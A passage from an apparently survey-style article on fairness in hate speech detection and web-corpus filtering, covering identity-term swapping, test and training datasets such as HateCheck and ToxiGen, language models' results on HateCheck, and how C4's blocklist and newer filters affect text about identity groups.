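Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use a language model, GPT-2, to decide which swaps to keep. They calculate a sentence's probability by multiplying GPT-2's next-word probabilities, and they keep a swap only if the new sentence is at least as probable as the original. The method uses the stereotypes GPT-2 learned from its training text to detect stereotyped sentences. For example, GPT-2 should assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism when "Muslim" is replaced with the name of a group without that stereotype,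 so the method would reject the swap.

They combined this rule with logit pairing on about 27,000 posts from Gab, a social network. The average gap in raw scores on template sentences fell from 1.99 to 0.87, and F1 stayed at 73.3. Swapping only in non-hateful posts left the gap at 1.98 and lowered F1 to 70.0. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the probability rule again produced a smaller gap and a higher F1.

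But a swapped sentence can be probable and still deserve a different label from the original. When the researchers themselves judged which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule probably also favours common terms, since a rare word tends to make any sentence less probable. Small groups, which have the fewest examples to begin with, would then receive few copies.

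### Asking people which swaps are fair

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked crowdworkers whether it would be unfair to treat two comments differently when one was a copy of the other rewritten to mention a different group. They took comments from Civil Comments and rewrote them using word lists, the language model GPT-3, and a program trained for the task. In one test, all the swaps stayed within a category, such as Christian to Muslim or male to female. For at least 94% of the pairs from each method, most workers thought that different treatment would be unfair.

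In a broader sample of 500 pairs, which also included swaps between categories, the figure was 78.8%. Many of the doubtful pairs replaced "boy" or "man" with a religion or ethnicity. "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" is a friendly question, but it sounds mocking with "Hindus" in place of "boys". Staying within a category seems to avoid many bad swaps, though the comparison isn't exact because the task was worded differently in the two tests.

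Dorner and colleagues then trained a classifier on about 5,500 human judgements to filter out pairs that people considered unequal. At its standard setting, it caught only 29% of these pairs, and filtering did not clearly improve the final toxicity model. Even a perfect filter might not have helped much, because most of the pairs didn't need to be removed. The workers who judged the pairs were mostly American and didn't necessarily belong to the groups mentioned, whose members might have judged differently.

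### Rewriting the whole sentence

Swapping words from a list also produces bad grammar. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", AugLy, a tool for altering text, wrote "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues at Meta paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages by hand, and collected 98,583 pairs of originals and rewrites. They used these to train a "perturber", a language model that takes a passage, a word in it and a target group, and changes that word and any others that need to agree with it. In a passage about Queen Victoria's marriage, it changed her to King Victor and adjusted other phrases to match, such as "his mother" and "unmarried young man". It left Albert unchanged, so "her husband" became "his husband" and the rewritten passage describes a king preparing to marry a man.

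Qian and colleagues accept such invented history, but warn against using the method for tasks that depend on facts, such as detecting misinformation. The perturber covers only gender, race and age, so it can't swap "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Its rewrites also replace the originals to keep the dataset the same size. With only two groups, this would swap the groups' contexts without balancing them.

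They used the perturber to rewrite 160 gigabytes of text and trained a language model, FairBERTa, on the result. FairBERTa showed significant bias on 36.7% of word-association tests, compared with 60.0% for RoBERTa, the same kind of model trained on the original text. Average accuracy on six language tasks was about the same. Other tests gave mixed results, and on one, age bias rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) repeated the approach with much smaller models and found that it reduced bias more than word-list swapping and slightly improved performance.

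General-purpose language models can rewrite text without thousands of human examples. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) used Google's LaMDA to rewrite harmless comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, LaMDA changed Muslims to Jews and also headscarves to yarmulkes. The study left out toxic comments, since many are toxic only because of a slur, and removing the slur changes the label.

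Three of the researchers rated the results. For comments about Islam, 62% of LaMDA's rewrites were usable, compared with 84.5% of simple swaps to Christian terms. On other topics, the two methods did about equally well. Swaps often failed for comments about transgender people because writers seldom name the majority group. A comment that says "cisgender athletes" instead of just "athletes" is still about transgender issues.

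Perspective's toxicity score dropped by an average of 0.15 when LaMDA removed the references to Islam, but by only 0.08 when a swap replaced them with references to Christianity. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective scored all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which a test that only compares one religion with another can't detect.

### Language models and Dutch hate speech

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,649 Dutch posts containing identity terms and compared four ways of replacing those terms to make copies for training. In two of the methods, a language model rewrote the posts, either choosing its own replacements or using a list of 85 terms. The third method swapped terms within categories from a dictionary, and the fourth used the probability rule of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues.

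The language model wrote better Dutch but made mistakes of its own. Working from the list, it produced "coming out as old". It also changed "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning "to discredit someone") into the meaningless "iemand wit maken". When not limited to the list, it replaced a football club's colours with words about education.

All four methods nearly eliminated the 0.36 gap between terms in harmless template sentences. But in toxic templates the gap grew from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32, so the models became less consistent at recognizing abuse of different groups. Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic copies caused this, but they didn't test it. Garg and colleagues had found the reverse on their templates, where augmentation narrowed the gap for toxic sentences and widened it for harmless ones. The effect evidently depends on the data and the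 model, and averaging over both kinds of sentence can hide it. Rewriting by language model was no better for detection either. Averaged over the four classes of post, F1 was between 0.61 and 0.63 for every method and for the original model.

### Swapping compared with other repairs

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared several ways to reduce bias in three language models used as toxicity classifiers, using about 400,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They first trained a rewriting model on Meta's human-written examples, but it often failed to change the identity words and did poorly on race and on religion, which Meta's categories didn't include. They also found errors in the examples, although Meta had audited 300 of them and judged the quality to be fairly high. In the end they used rules to swap identity words within each category.

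| Repair | Pairs improved on all three fairness measures | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping terms | 7 of 9 | slightly higher |
| Adding synthetic toxic comments to equalize the groups' toxic shares | 2 of 9 | lower |
| Both | 5 of 9 | lower still |

Each of the nine pairs combines one model with gender, race or religion. The measures compare false positives, toxic comments caught, and AUC across groups. Swapping failed twice, both times for race. Elsafoury and colleagues also tried removing bias from the models' internal vectors, much as Speer did with word embeddings. Doing this before training on the comments didn't help on most measures, and doing it afterwards left the classifiers little better than guessing.

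In the swapped data, identity terms had equal toxic shares only within each category. About 20% of comments mentioning Black, white or Asian people were toxic, compared with about 10% of those mentioning Muslims, Christians or Jews. Adding synthetic comments raised the share to around 50% for all groups, and the classifiers then flagged more harmless comments. Equal shares therefore worked better when they were low, though the quality of the synthetic text may also have mattered. Elsafoury and colleagues made the test set by the same kind of swapping as the training data and didn't exclude swaps that change the label, so the tests favoured swapping, the method that did best.

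### From labels to written answers

Swap tests can also make general instability look like bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated a study in which language models had recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. For four of the five significant differences, harmless changes to the wording also had a significant effect. The paper recommends measuring how often such changes alter a model's answer, and counting only the excess over that rate as an effect of identity. Qian and colleagues had no such baseline when they reported that training on rewritten task data cut the share of RoBERTa's predictions that changed after a swap from 4.7% to 3.2%.

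*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies swapping to models that write answers. It found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, improved answers overall but widened the differences in their quality between demographic groups. The paper's alternative method gives the model a joint reward for its answers to a matched pair of prompts, much as logit pairing compares two scores. This narrowed the differences without lowering overall quality. The paper also tests prompts where identity should affect the answer and reports that the models still adapted to it.

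## Datasets written to contain hateful and harmless sentences about the same groups

Swapping terms only rearranges the contexts a dataset already has. Some researchers instead write hateful and harmless sentences about the same groups, which lets them choose how many of each kind to include for each group. They use these datasets to test existing classifiers or train new ones.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short English sentences for testing hate speech classifiers, grouped into 29 tests, 18 of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless ones. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, so "You make me sick" counts as harmless. Many harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by only a word or two, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

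To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. The interviewees worried most often that moderation systems punish counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions hate to oppose it. The researchers took their categories from discrimination law and covered women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, but not Jews.

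Most of the sentences in HateCheck come from templates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) counts 421 templates that appear with all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. This gives exact cross-term parity, since 77.2% of these sentences are hateful for every group. The share across the whole dataset is lower, at 68.8%, so HateCheck doesn't have base-rate parity.

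A program that flagged every template sentence naming a group would be right 77% of the time, and three of the four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested did worse than that for every group. The results for each type of harmless sentence are more informative, so the table gives the percentage of each type that each classifier got right. Two of the classifiers are versions of the language model BERT, one trained on tweets collected by Thomas Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets collected by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues. The others are Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, another commercial tool.

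| Type of sentence | Example | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral identity statement | "I live with two [group]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive identity statement | "[group] are great" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Reclaimed slur | a slur the speaker uses for himself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
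| Counter-speech quoting hate | a quoted insult, called hurtful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech mentioning hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful sentences | | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja's perfect scores mean little because it labeled almost everything harmless. Perspective handled neutral statements fairly well but flagged nearly half of the positive ones as hateful, perhaps because "[group] are great" has the same form as an insult. Perspective also flagged every reclaimed use of three of the five slurs in the test.

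The two BERT models have the same design but failed on different groups. The Davidson version correctly classified only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Because 77% of those sentences are hateful, it must have missed at least 55% of the hateful ones. Skewed training text can evidently lead a model to treat an identity term as too weak a sign of hate, as well as too strong a one.

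The harmless sentences are plausible but not very lifelike. According to the project's data statement, one researcher wrote most of them in three weeks. Five annotators checked each sentence, and at most one found any given sentence unrealistic. Still, few people would write "I live with two Muslims". Röttger and colleagues also left out jokes, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They warn that a good score only shows that a classifier lacks the particular weaknesses they tested for.

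### Edited pairs

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a training dataset written by twenty annotators. They tried to write sentences that a classifier would mislabel, and they saw its label after each attempt. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, and the annotators then tried to trick the new version. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. In the last three rounds, half the entries are copies of the other half, edited as little as possible to reverse the label.

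For example, an annotator might turn "Muslims are a threat to the UK" into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Suppose a classifier looks only at the word "Muslims". It must give both sentences the same probability p of being hateful, and its total penalty in training is

−log p − log(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when p is one half, at about 0.69 per sentence (using natural logarithms). To do any better, the classifier has to use the word "not". In a dataset where nine in ten sentences about Muslims are hateful, the same crude classifier could lower its average penalty to 0.33 by setting p to 0.9. Its penalty on edited pairs is about twice as large, which creates a stronger training signal to replace the crude rule.

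A model trained on copies of a sentence that differ only in the identity term, all with the same label, learns that the term doesn't affect the label. In an edited pair like the one above, the term stays the same but the label changes, so the model learns that the label depends on some other word.

Some edits remove the identity term, because annotators could also make an insult harmless by changing its target, for instance from "black people" to "the local council". The term then appears only in the hateful sentence, so the pair strengthens its link with hate. A model should learn this distinction, since the same words aren't hate speech when they're about a council, but the pair works against lexical parity. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many edits were of this kind.

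The dataset has minimal parity for the main groups. It is unclear whether it meets a stricter version, because only hateful entries are labelled by group. There are 2,278 hateful entries about Black people and 575 about disabled people, but no counts of harmless entries about either group. The researchers gave annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on, including refugees, Hindus and working-class people. Abuse of men, white people or heterosexuals did not count as hate, so a term like "white people" could hardly reach parity with "black people".

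These sentences are closer to real posts than HateCheck's. In the second round, some annotators used templates and changed only the group, which the researchers banned because such sentences were too easy for the model. In the third and fourth rounds, annotators adapted material from real hate sites. In the fourth, each annotator concentrated on one group and also looked for difficult harmless material, such as neutral discussions of that group. Realism made labelling harder, and agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth.

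The share of entries that tricked the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth, and accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. The edited pairs probably contributed to these improvements. A model retrained on the first round's entries, which included no pairs and were 65% hateful, correctly classified only 67% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, fewer than the model before it, while the final model correctly classified 93%. But the later data differed in other ways too, and the researchers didn't train a model without the pairs for comparison.

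HateCheck was also not a fully independent test. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and in the second round annotators used a list of known weaknesses much like the ones HateCheck tests. Twenty-one entries are identical to HateCheck sentences except for capitals and punctuation.

### ToxiGen

Human writers are slow and expensive, so for *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Native Americans, Mexicans and people with mental disabilities. They gave it a few sentences about a group, either all toxic or all benign, and it wrote more of the same kind. The benign examples came partly from news articles and blogs, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. Over 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swear words, because the researchers wanted abuse that classifiers tend to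 miss. For about 5% of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 toward text that the classifier would misjudge.

ToxiGen's labels come very close to base-rate parity, with 49.9% of statements labeled toxic overall and between 48.0% and 50.9% for every group. But the labels are based on the examples GPT-3 was shown rather than the statements it wrote. When people judged 8,960 of the statements, they rated 58% of those from toxic examples as toxic and 90% of those from benign examples as harmless. Where the classifier had been used, the figures were 67% and 93%. By these judgments, only about a third of ToxiGen is toxic, and Hartvigsen and colleagues don't say whether that share is the same for each group. Annotators also found no reference to the intended group in 30% of the ordinary statements.

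The ToxiGen paper's summary reports that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. This figure covers only statements that annotators had already judged toxic, so it does not measure the accuracy of the dataset's labels. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled ToxiGen and four other datasets, found ToxiGen's toxicity labels "particularly noisy". A model trained on them learns to flag many harmless statements, even though no group's name predicts the label. Hartvigsen and colleagues also released labels from a classifier trained on the human judgements, which may correct some of the errors.

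Even with the noisy labels, training on ToxiGen improved HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting abuse, on three sets of human-written text. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one set of social media posts, from 0.60 to 0.67 on tweets with implicit hate, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the sentences of Vidgen and colleagues. It rose more on ToxiGen's own test statements, from 0.57 to 0.96, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to GPT-3's writing. The researchers didn't separately measure false positives on harmless mentions of each group, although reducing these was one of their main aims.

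Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of groups reflects an American view of who faces discrimination. The statements are machine-generated, but most annotators took 90.5% of a sample to be written by a person. One reads naturally as a woman's account of why she began to wear a headscarf at 12.

### New cues

Even when the identity terms are balanced, a model can learn other shortcuts, such as a pattern that all the hateful sentences share, and then miss hate in any other form. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, examined this with real tweets that Michael Wiegand and two colleagues collected in 2022. In every tweet, a group is the subject of a negative verb, as in "jews are disrupting the world peace". Annotators judged 57% of the tweets hateful and 43% harmless.

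Parent and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on these tweets and tested them on implicit hate in more varied wording. The table gives F1 scores. For the last column, they added a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data and tested on the rest.

| Classifier | Tested on the same pattern | Tested on varied tweets | Varied tweets, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
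| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

Unfamiliar groups explain only part of the drop. The original tweets are about women, Jews, Muslims and gay people, and naive Bayes still scored only 65.3 on varied tweets about the same groups. Parent and colleagues attribute the drop to the uniform syntax. They may be right, but the two sets of tweets also differ in vocabulary and in who labelled them, and the experiment can't separate these causes. They also left out large language models, whose training data might already include the test tweets. Whatever the cause, a modest number of varied examples reversed most of the drop for two of the three classifiers.

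Vidgen and colleagues' data show a similar effect in sentences people invented. A model trained only on the first round, when annotators relied on their imagination, had an F1 score of 92.2 on that round's test sentences but 47.7 on the third round's, which drew on real hate sites. Individual annotators' writing habits also affected performance, which dropped substantially when the researchers tested a model on sentences by annotators whose work it hadn't seen.

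Edits can also become cues. If annotators often make hateful sentences harmless by adding "not", a model may learn to treat "not" as a sign that a sentence is harmless, and miss a sentence claiming that some group's lives do not matter. HateCheck includes a test for this error.

ToxiGen also has cues that could reveal a sentence's label. Benign statements about women average 64 characters and toxic ones 81, while for Asian people the benign statements are longer, averaging 93 characters to 77. A model could learn to label short sentences about women as benign and short ones about Asian people as toxic. Dixon and colleagues balanced their Wikipedia passages by length to keep a model from learning such patterns. The tone of GPT-3's examples is another likely cue, because a model that had learned only to tell news from forum posts would get many of the labels right.

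### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The dataset leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English ones.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to help choose the groups, so the lists differ. People living with HIV appear in the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers only in those for Thailand. Language models drafted translations of 655 English templates, and native speakers corrected them. Filling every template with every group on a country's list should give cross-term parity, though later checks may have slightly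 reduced it. Three native speakers read each of 16,415 sentences, and 13,579 passed.

Ng and colleagues had a Southeast Asian language model write 19,802 more sentences in a casual local style. In a sample of 400, 72% passed the same kind of check. The most common fault was that a sentence didn't fit the test it was written for, and in Indonesian fewer than half fit. If a sentence meant as counter-speech is actually hateful, a classifier that correctly labels it as hate would be marked wrong.

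On the translated sentences, OpenAI's o3 did best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Google's Gemini scored between 76.5 and 84.6. DeepSeek scored between 66.0 and 77.3, lower in every language than Gemma, Google's smaller open model. Counter-speech was the hardest type of sentence for models without extra training. Like the ten-language set, SEAHateCheck has no reclaimed slurs, so scores on it aren't comparable with those on the English original.

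### Large language models on HateCheck

Language models now wrongly flag plain mentions of a group as hateful much less often than counter-speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of HateCheck's neutral identity statements and 15% of the positive ones, but 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate.

Wang and Song tested four newer models from Chinese companies on HateCheck in September 2026. Each model's accuracy, averaged across hateful and harmless sentences, was between 95% and 97%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest scorer, correctly classified 84% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless sentences involving Black people, but eight of these contained reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen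 its sentences in training, and new sentences would be a stricter test.

The clearest remaining gap is in how often the models missed hate. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates (9.2%) when they were about women, but an average of 0.9% when they were about other groups. The gap for DeepSeek's model was about half as large. The models' explanations also differed. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hatred of a group, but the same sentence about women as personal dislike of one person.

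Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women only shrank from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4 began to miss more hate against them, sometimes giving that omission as its reason.

Some of the gap for women may come from the templates. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" is weaker evidence of hatred of women in general. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be about one person.

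## Filtering web text for language models

HateCheck and ToxiGen label every sentence, so anyone can count how many of their sentences about Muslims are hateful. Language models learn mostly from unlabeled web pages, where parity concerns the text around an identity term (sentiment parity, version (c)). Nobody can write or swap sentences by hand for billions of pages, so dataset builders mostly delete pages. Each deletion changes which words appear near "gay" or "Muslim" in the training data.

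### How Google cleaned C4

Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus that Bender and colleagues criticized, from Common Crawl's snapshot of the web for April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe the main steps. Google's program deleted:

- lines with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation
- pages with fewer than five sentences or with placeholder text
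- pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English
- pages containing any word on a blocklist of about 400

The blocklist used to filter C4 came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of its autocomplete suggestions. C4's filter removes a whole page if it contains any word on the list.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 7.6% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion words and punctuation marks to 156 billion). The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as the pages that remained. A long page has more chances to contain a blocked word, so the blocklist is more likely to delete long articles and documents, whatever their subject.

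### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care.

The pointwise mutual information between identity terms and deletion by the blocklist was highest for words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", and lower for words for race and ethnicity. Since "heterosexual" also scored high, the blocklist seems to filter out the subject of sex more than gay people as such. But straight people can describe their lives without using the word "heterosexual", so the loss falls mainly on people who aren't straight.

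The researchers also read random samples of deleted pages, apparently 50 with the word "lesbian" and 50 with "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples are small, the true shares could be from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

Removal rates differed even more by dialect. A statistical model built from 60 million tweets estimated which variety of English each page most resembled. The blocklist deleted 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% in White-aligned English.

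African American English accounts for just 0.07% of pages in the finished C4 corpus. The blocklist is only a small part of the reason, because the same figures imply a share of about 0.11% without it. Either such pages were already rare, or a model trained on tweets seldom recognizes the dialect in longer web text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is also often underrepresented and misrepresented in more recent open corpora.

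### When a filter improves the balance

The blocklist deleted many harmless pages about gay people, as Bender and colleagues feared. Deleting them makes the remaining pages about gay people more hostile on average only if the filter deletes a smaller share of the hostile pages than of the harmless ones. Similarly, a keyword search skews a dataset only if it catches hateful and harmless uses of a word at different rates.

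Suppose 1,000 pages mention "gay", 700 of them friendly and 300 hostile. The table compares three invented filters.

| Filter | Friendly pages deleted | Hostile pages deleted | Pages left | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Blocklist of sexual words | 280 (40%) | 60 (20%) | 660 | 36% |
| Random deletion of half the pages | 350 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 500 | 30% |
| Classifier that uses context | 70 (10%) | 180 (60%) | 750 | 16% |

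The blocklist worsens the balance and the classifier improves it, although both delete friendly pages. Random deletion doesn't change the balance, but it halves the number of pages from which a model could learn about gay people.

The same reasoning applies to the audit of C4. About 36% of the deleted pages containing "gay" were inoffensive. If more than 36% of all pages with the word were inoffensive before filtering, which seems likely, the blocklist raised the inoffensive share. But "offensive" here covers pornography as well as abuse. A blocklist that deletes a lot of gay pornography and few attacks on gay people would lower the share of offensive pages but raise the share of hostile ones. Dodge and colleagues didn't count pornography and abuse separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether the blocklist made C4 more hostile to gay people overall.

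C4 kept some hostile text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 0.01% of its documents were toxic according to a word list, but 5.75% according to a classifier. The classifier may have made mistakes, and a single toxic sentence was enough for a document to count as toxic. Still, the gap is consistent with the point that much abuse contains no taboo words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all.

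### Early evidence on outputs, 2020 to 2022

Several older studies linked the text around identity terms to what models produce. They tested models that few people would now choose, so their figures are out of date.

Dodge and colleagues examined UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on Google's T5, which was trained on C4. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver, though nothing in the text gave the answer. Across many such questions about 15 ethnicities, the model's choices favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%.

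The researchers then looked for the same difference in C4 by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". In paragraphs with "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". The difference is in the same direction, but its size depends on the word list. It was 7.5 percentage points with the list the researchers trusted most, and 2.0 and 1.4 points with two others. They say they had not shown that the text was the cause.

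In C4's articles from Al Jazeera, 42.5% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" and 42.8% of those near "Arab" were positive. In its articles from the *New York Times*, the shares were 74.0% and 69.5%. A dataset built only from the Al Jazeera articles would therefore have almost perfect sentiment parity between the two terms, but most of the sentiment words near both would be negative.

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) studied 56 phrases for disabled people. Perspective gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. These are extreme cases. When the researchers replaced "he" or "she" with a disability phrase in 1,000 real Reddit sentences, the score rose by an average of only 0.007 for phrases that style guides recommend and 0.057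 for phrases they advise against, though the increases were larger for some kinds of disability.

They also had the language model BERT fill in the blank in sentences such as "A deaf person is ___". To keep the identity term from affecting the sentiment score, they moved each predicted word into the sentence "A person is ___" before scoring it. BERT's predicted words were negative more often for most disability phrases than for phrases that didn't mention a disability.

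Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a possible explanation in the Civil Comments data. Of 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. They balanced the toxic and harmless comments by repeating toxic ones, then looked for words that were unusually common near mentions of mental illness. "Homeless", "guns" and "drugs" still stood out, and "homeless" ranked above "treatment" and "help". Balancing the labels had left the grim topics in place, as it did for "Muslim" in the invented dataset of 1,000 sentences. The comments can't have directly caused BERT's behaviour, because BERT learned from Wikipedia and books. At most, they show how people tend to write about mental illness.

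Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used the same fill-in-the-blank method on five models in *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*. One completion was "The demisexual was hired as a joke" (a demisexual person feels sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond). They report that Perspective flagged 13% of the models' most likely completions as attacks on identity, although their figures for the five models average nearer 12%. The true rate was probably lower, because Perspective scored the whole sentence, including the identity term. When the researchers read 13 flagged sentences about demisexual people, they found that four were positive or neutral.

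Three years after Hutchinson's study, *Automated Ableism* (2023) tested four commercial sentiment services and two toxicity tools, and all six still rated sentences worse when they mentioned disability.

### How builders filter now

Builders of recent corpora filter less by single forbidden words and more with classifiers, but they rarely check what happens to identity terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 reports on language models and corpora. For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of how the developers filtered harmful text. They also found that interest in the problem faded after 2021, as developers focused on correcting models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict web text.

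They then ran seven filters on samples of web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one deleted. The table gives the results for Western men and women.

| Filter | Mentions of men deleted | Mentions of women deleted |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
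| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

Every filter aimed at harmful content deleted text about women more often than text about men, partly because many of the women in the deleted text were pornographic actors. The filters therefore didn't react only to gender. The results cover named people who have Wikipedia pages, not words like "woman" or "deaf".

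Quality filters deleted far more text than toxicity filters did. A quality filter keeps pages that resemble text chosen as an example of good writing, and it does little to remove abuse. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful, so the harmful share of the corpus rose. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a language model predicted slang terms was correlated with the quality scores of the sentences containing them, but not significantly with their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that auditing toxicity filters alone may miss the larger cause of a group's absence.

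Builders who publish their methods differ in what they check:

- *Dolma* (2024) describes a toxicity filter trained on comments that Jigsaw had released with labels. Its builders tested whether the filter was harsher on the English of some countries than others.
- *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) counts eleven words for age, gender and religion in samples of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). "Man" was much more frequent than "woman", and "christian" than any other religious term tested.
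- *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics, one of them "Adult Content", and 20 levels of quality. Its builders can then choose how much to take from each of the 480 groups.
- *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which reports on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, says only that a model detects data its policy prohibits.

Sorting by topic should remove less text containing identity terms than a blocklist does, since a builder can include less pornography without deleting every page that contains the word "sex". But none of these measurements, including frequency counts and tests across national varieties of English, would show whether "Muslim" appears mostly in hostile or grim text.

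*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, gives the most detailed recent account. The model's builders trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages on texts that people or programs had rated for five kinds of harm, four of which were bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. They counted any rating above zero as toxic and trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. They then deleted the 5% of documents in each language that the classifiers scored highest. They did not apply this filter to collections of code, mathematics and educational pages, which they regarded as already filtered.

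This procedure balances the labels but not the identity terms. Because four of the five kinds of harm concern identity, the toxic examples probably contain many names of groups. Unless the harmless half contains about as many, the classifier can learn the one-sided association that Dixon and colleagues found with "gay", and the filter would then delete friendly pages too. The report's description of its data shows how scores vary by language but not by identity term, so the size of this problem is unknown. Another drawback is that the filter deletes a fixed 5% of each language's web pages, whether they are mostly civil or mostly vicious. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the same filters.

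### Whether to remove toxic text at all

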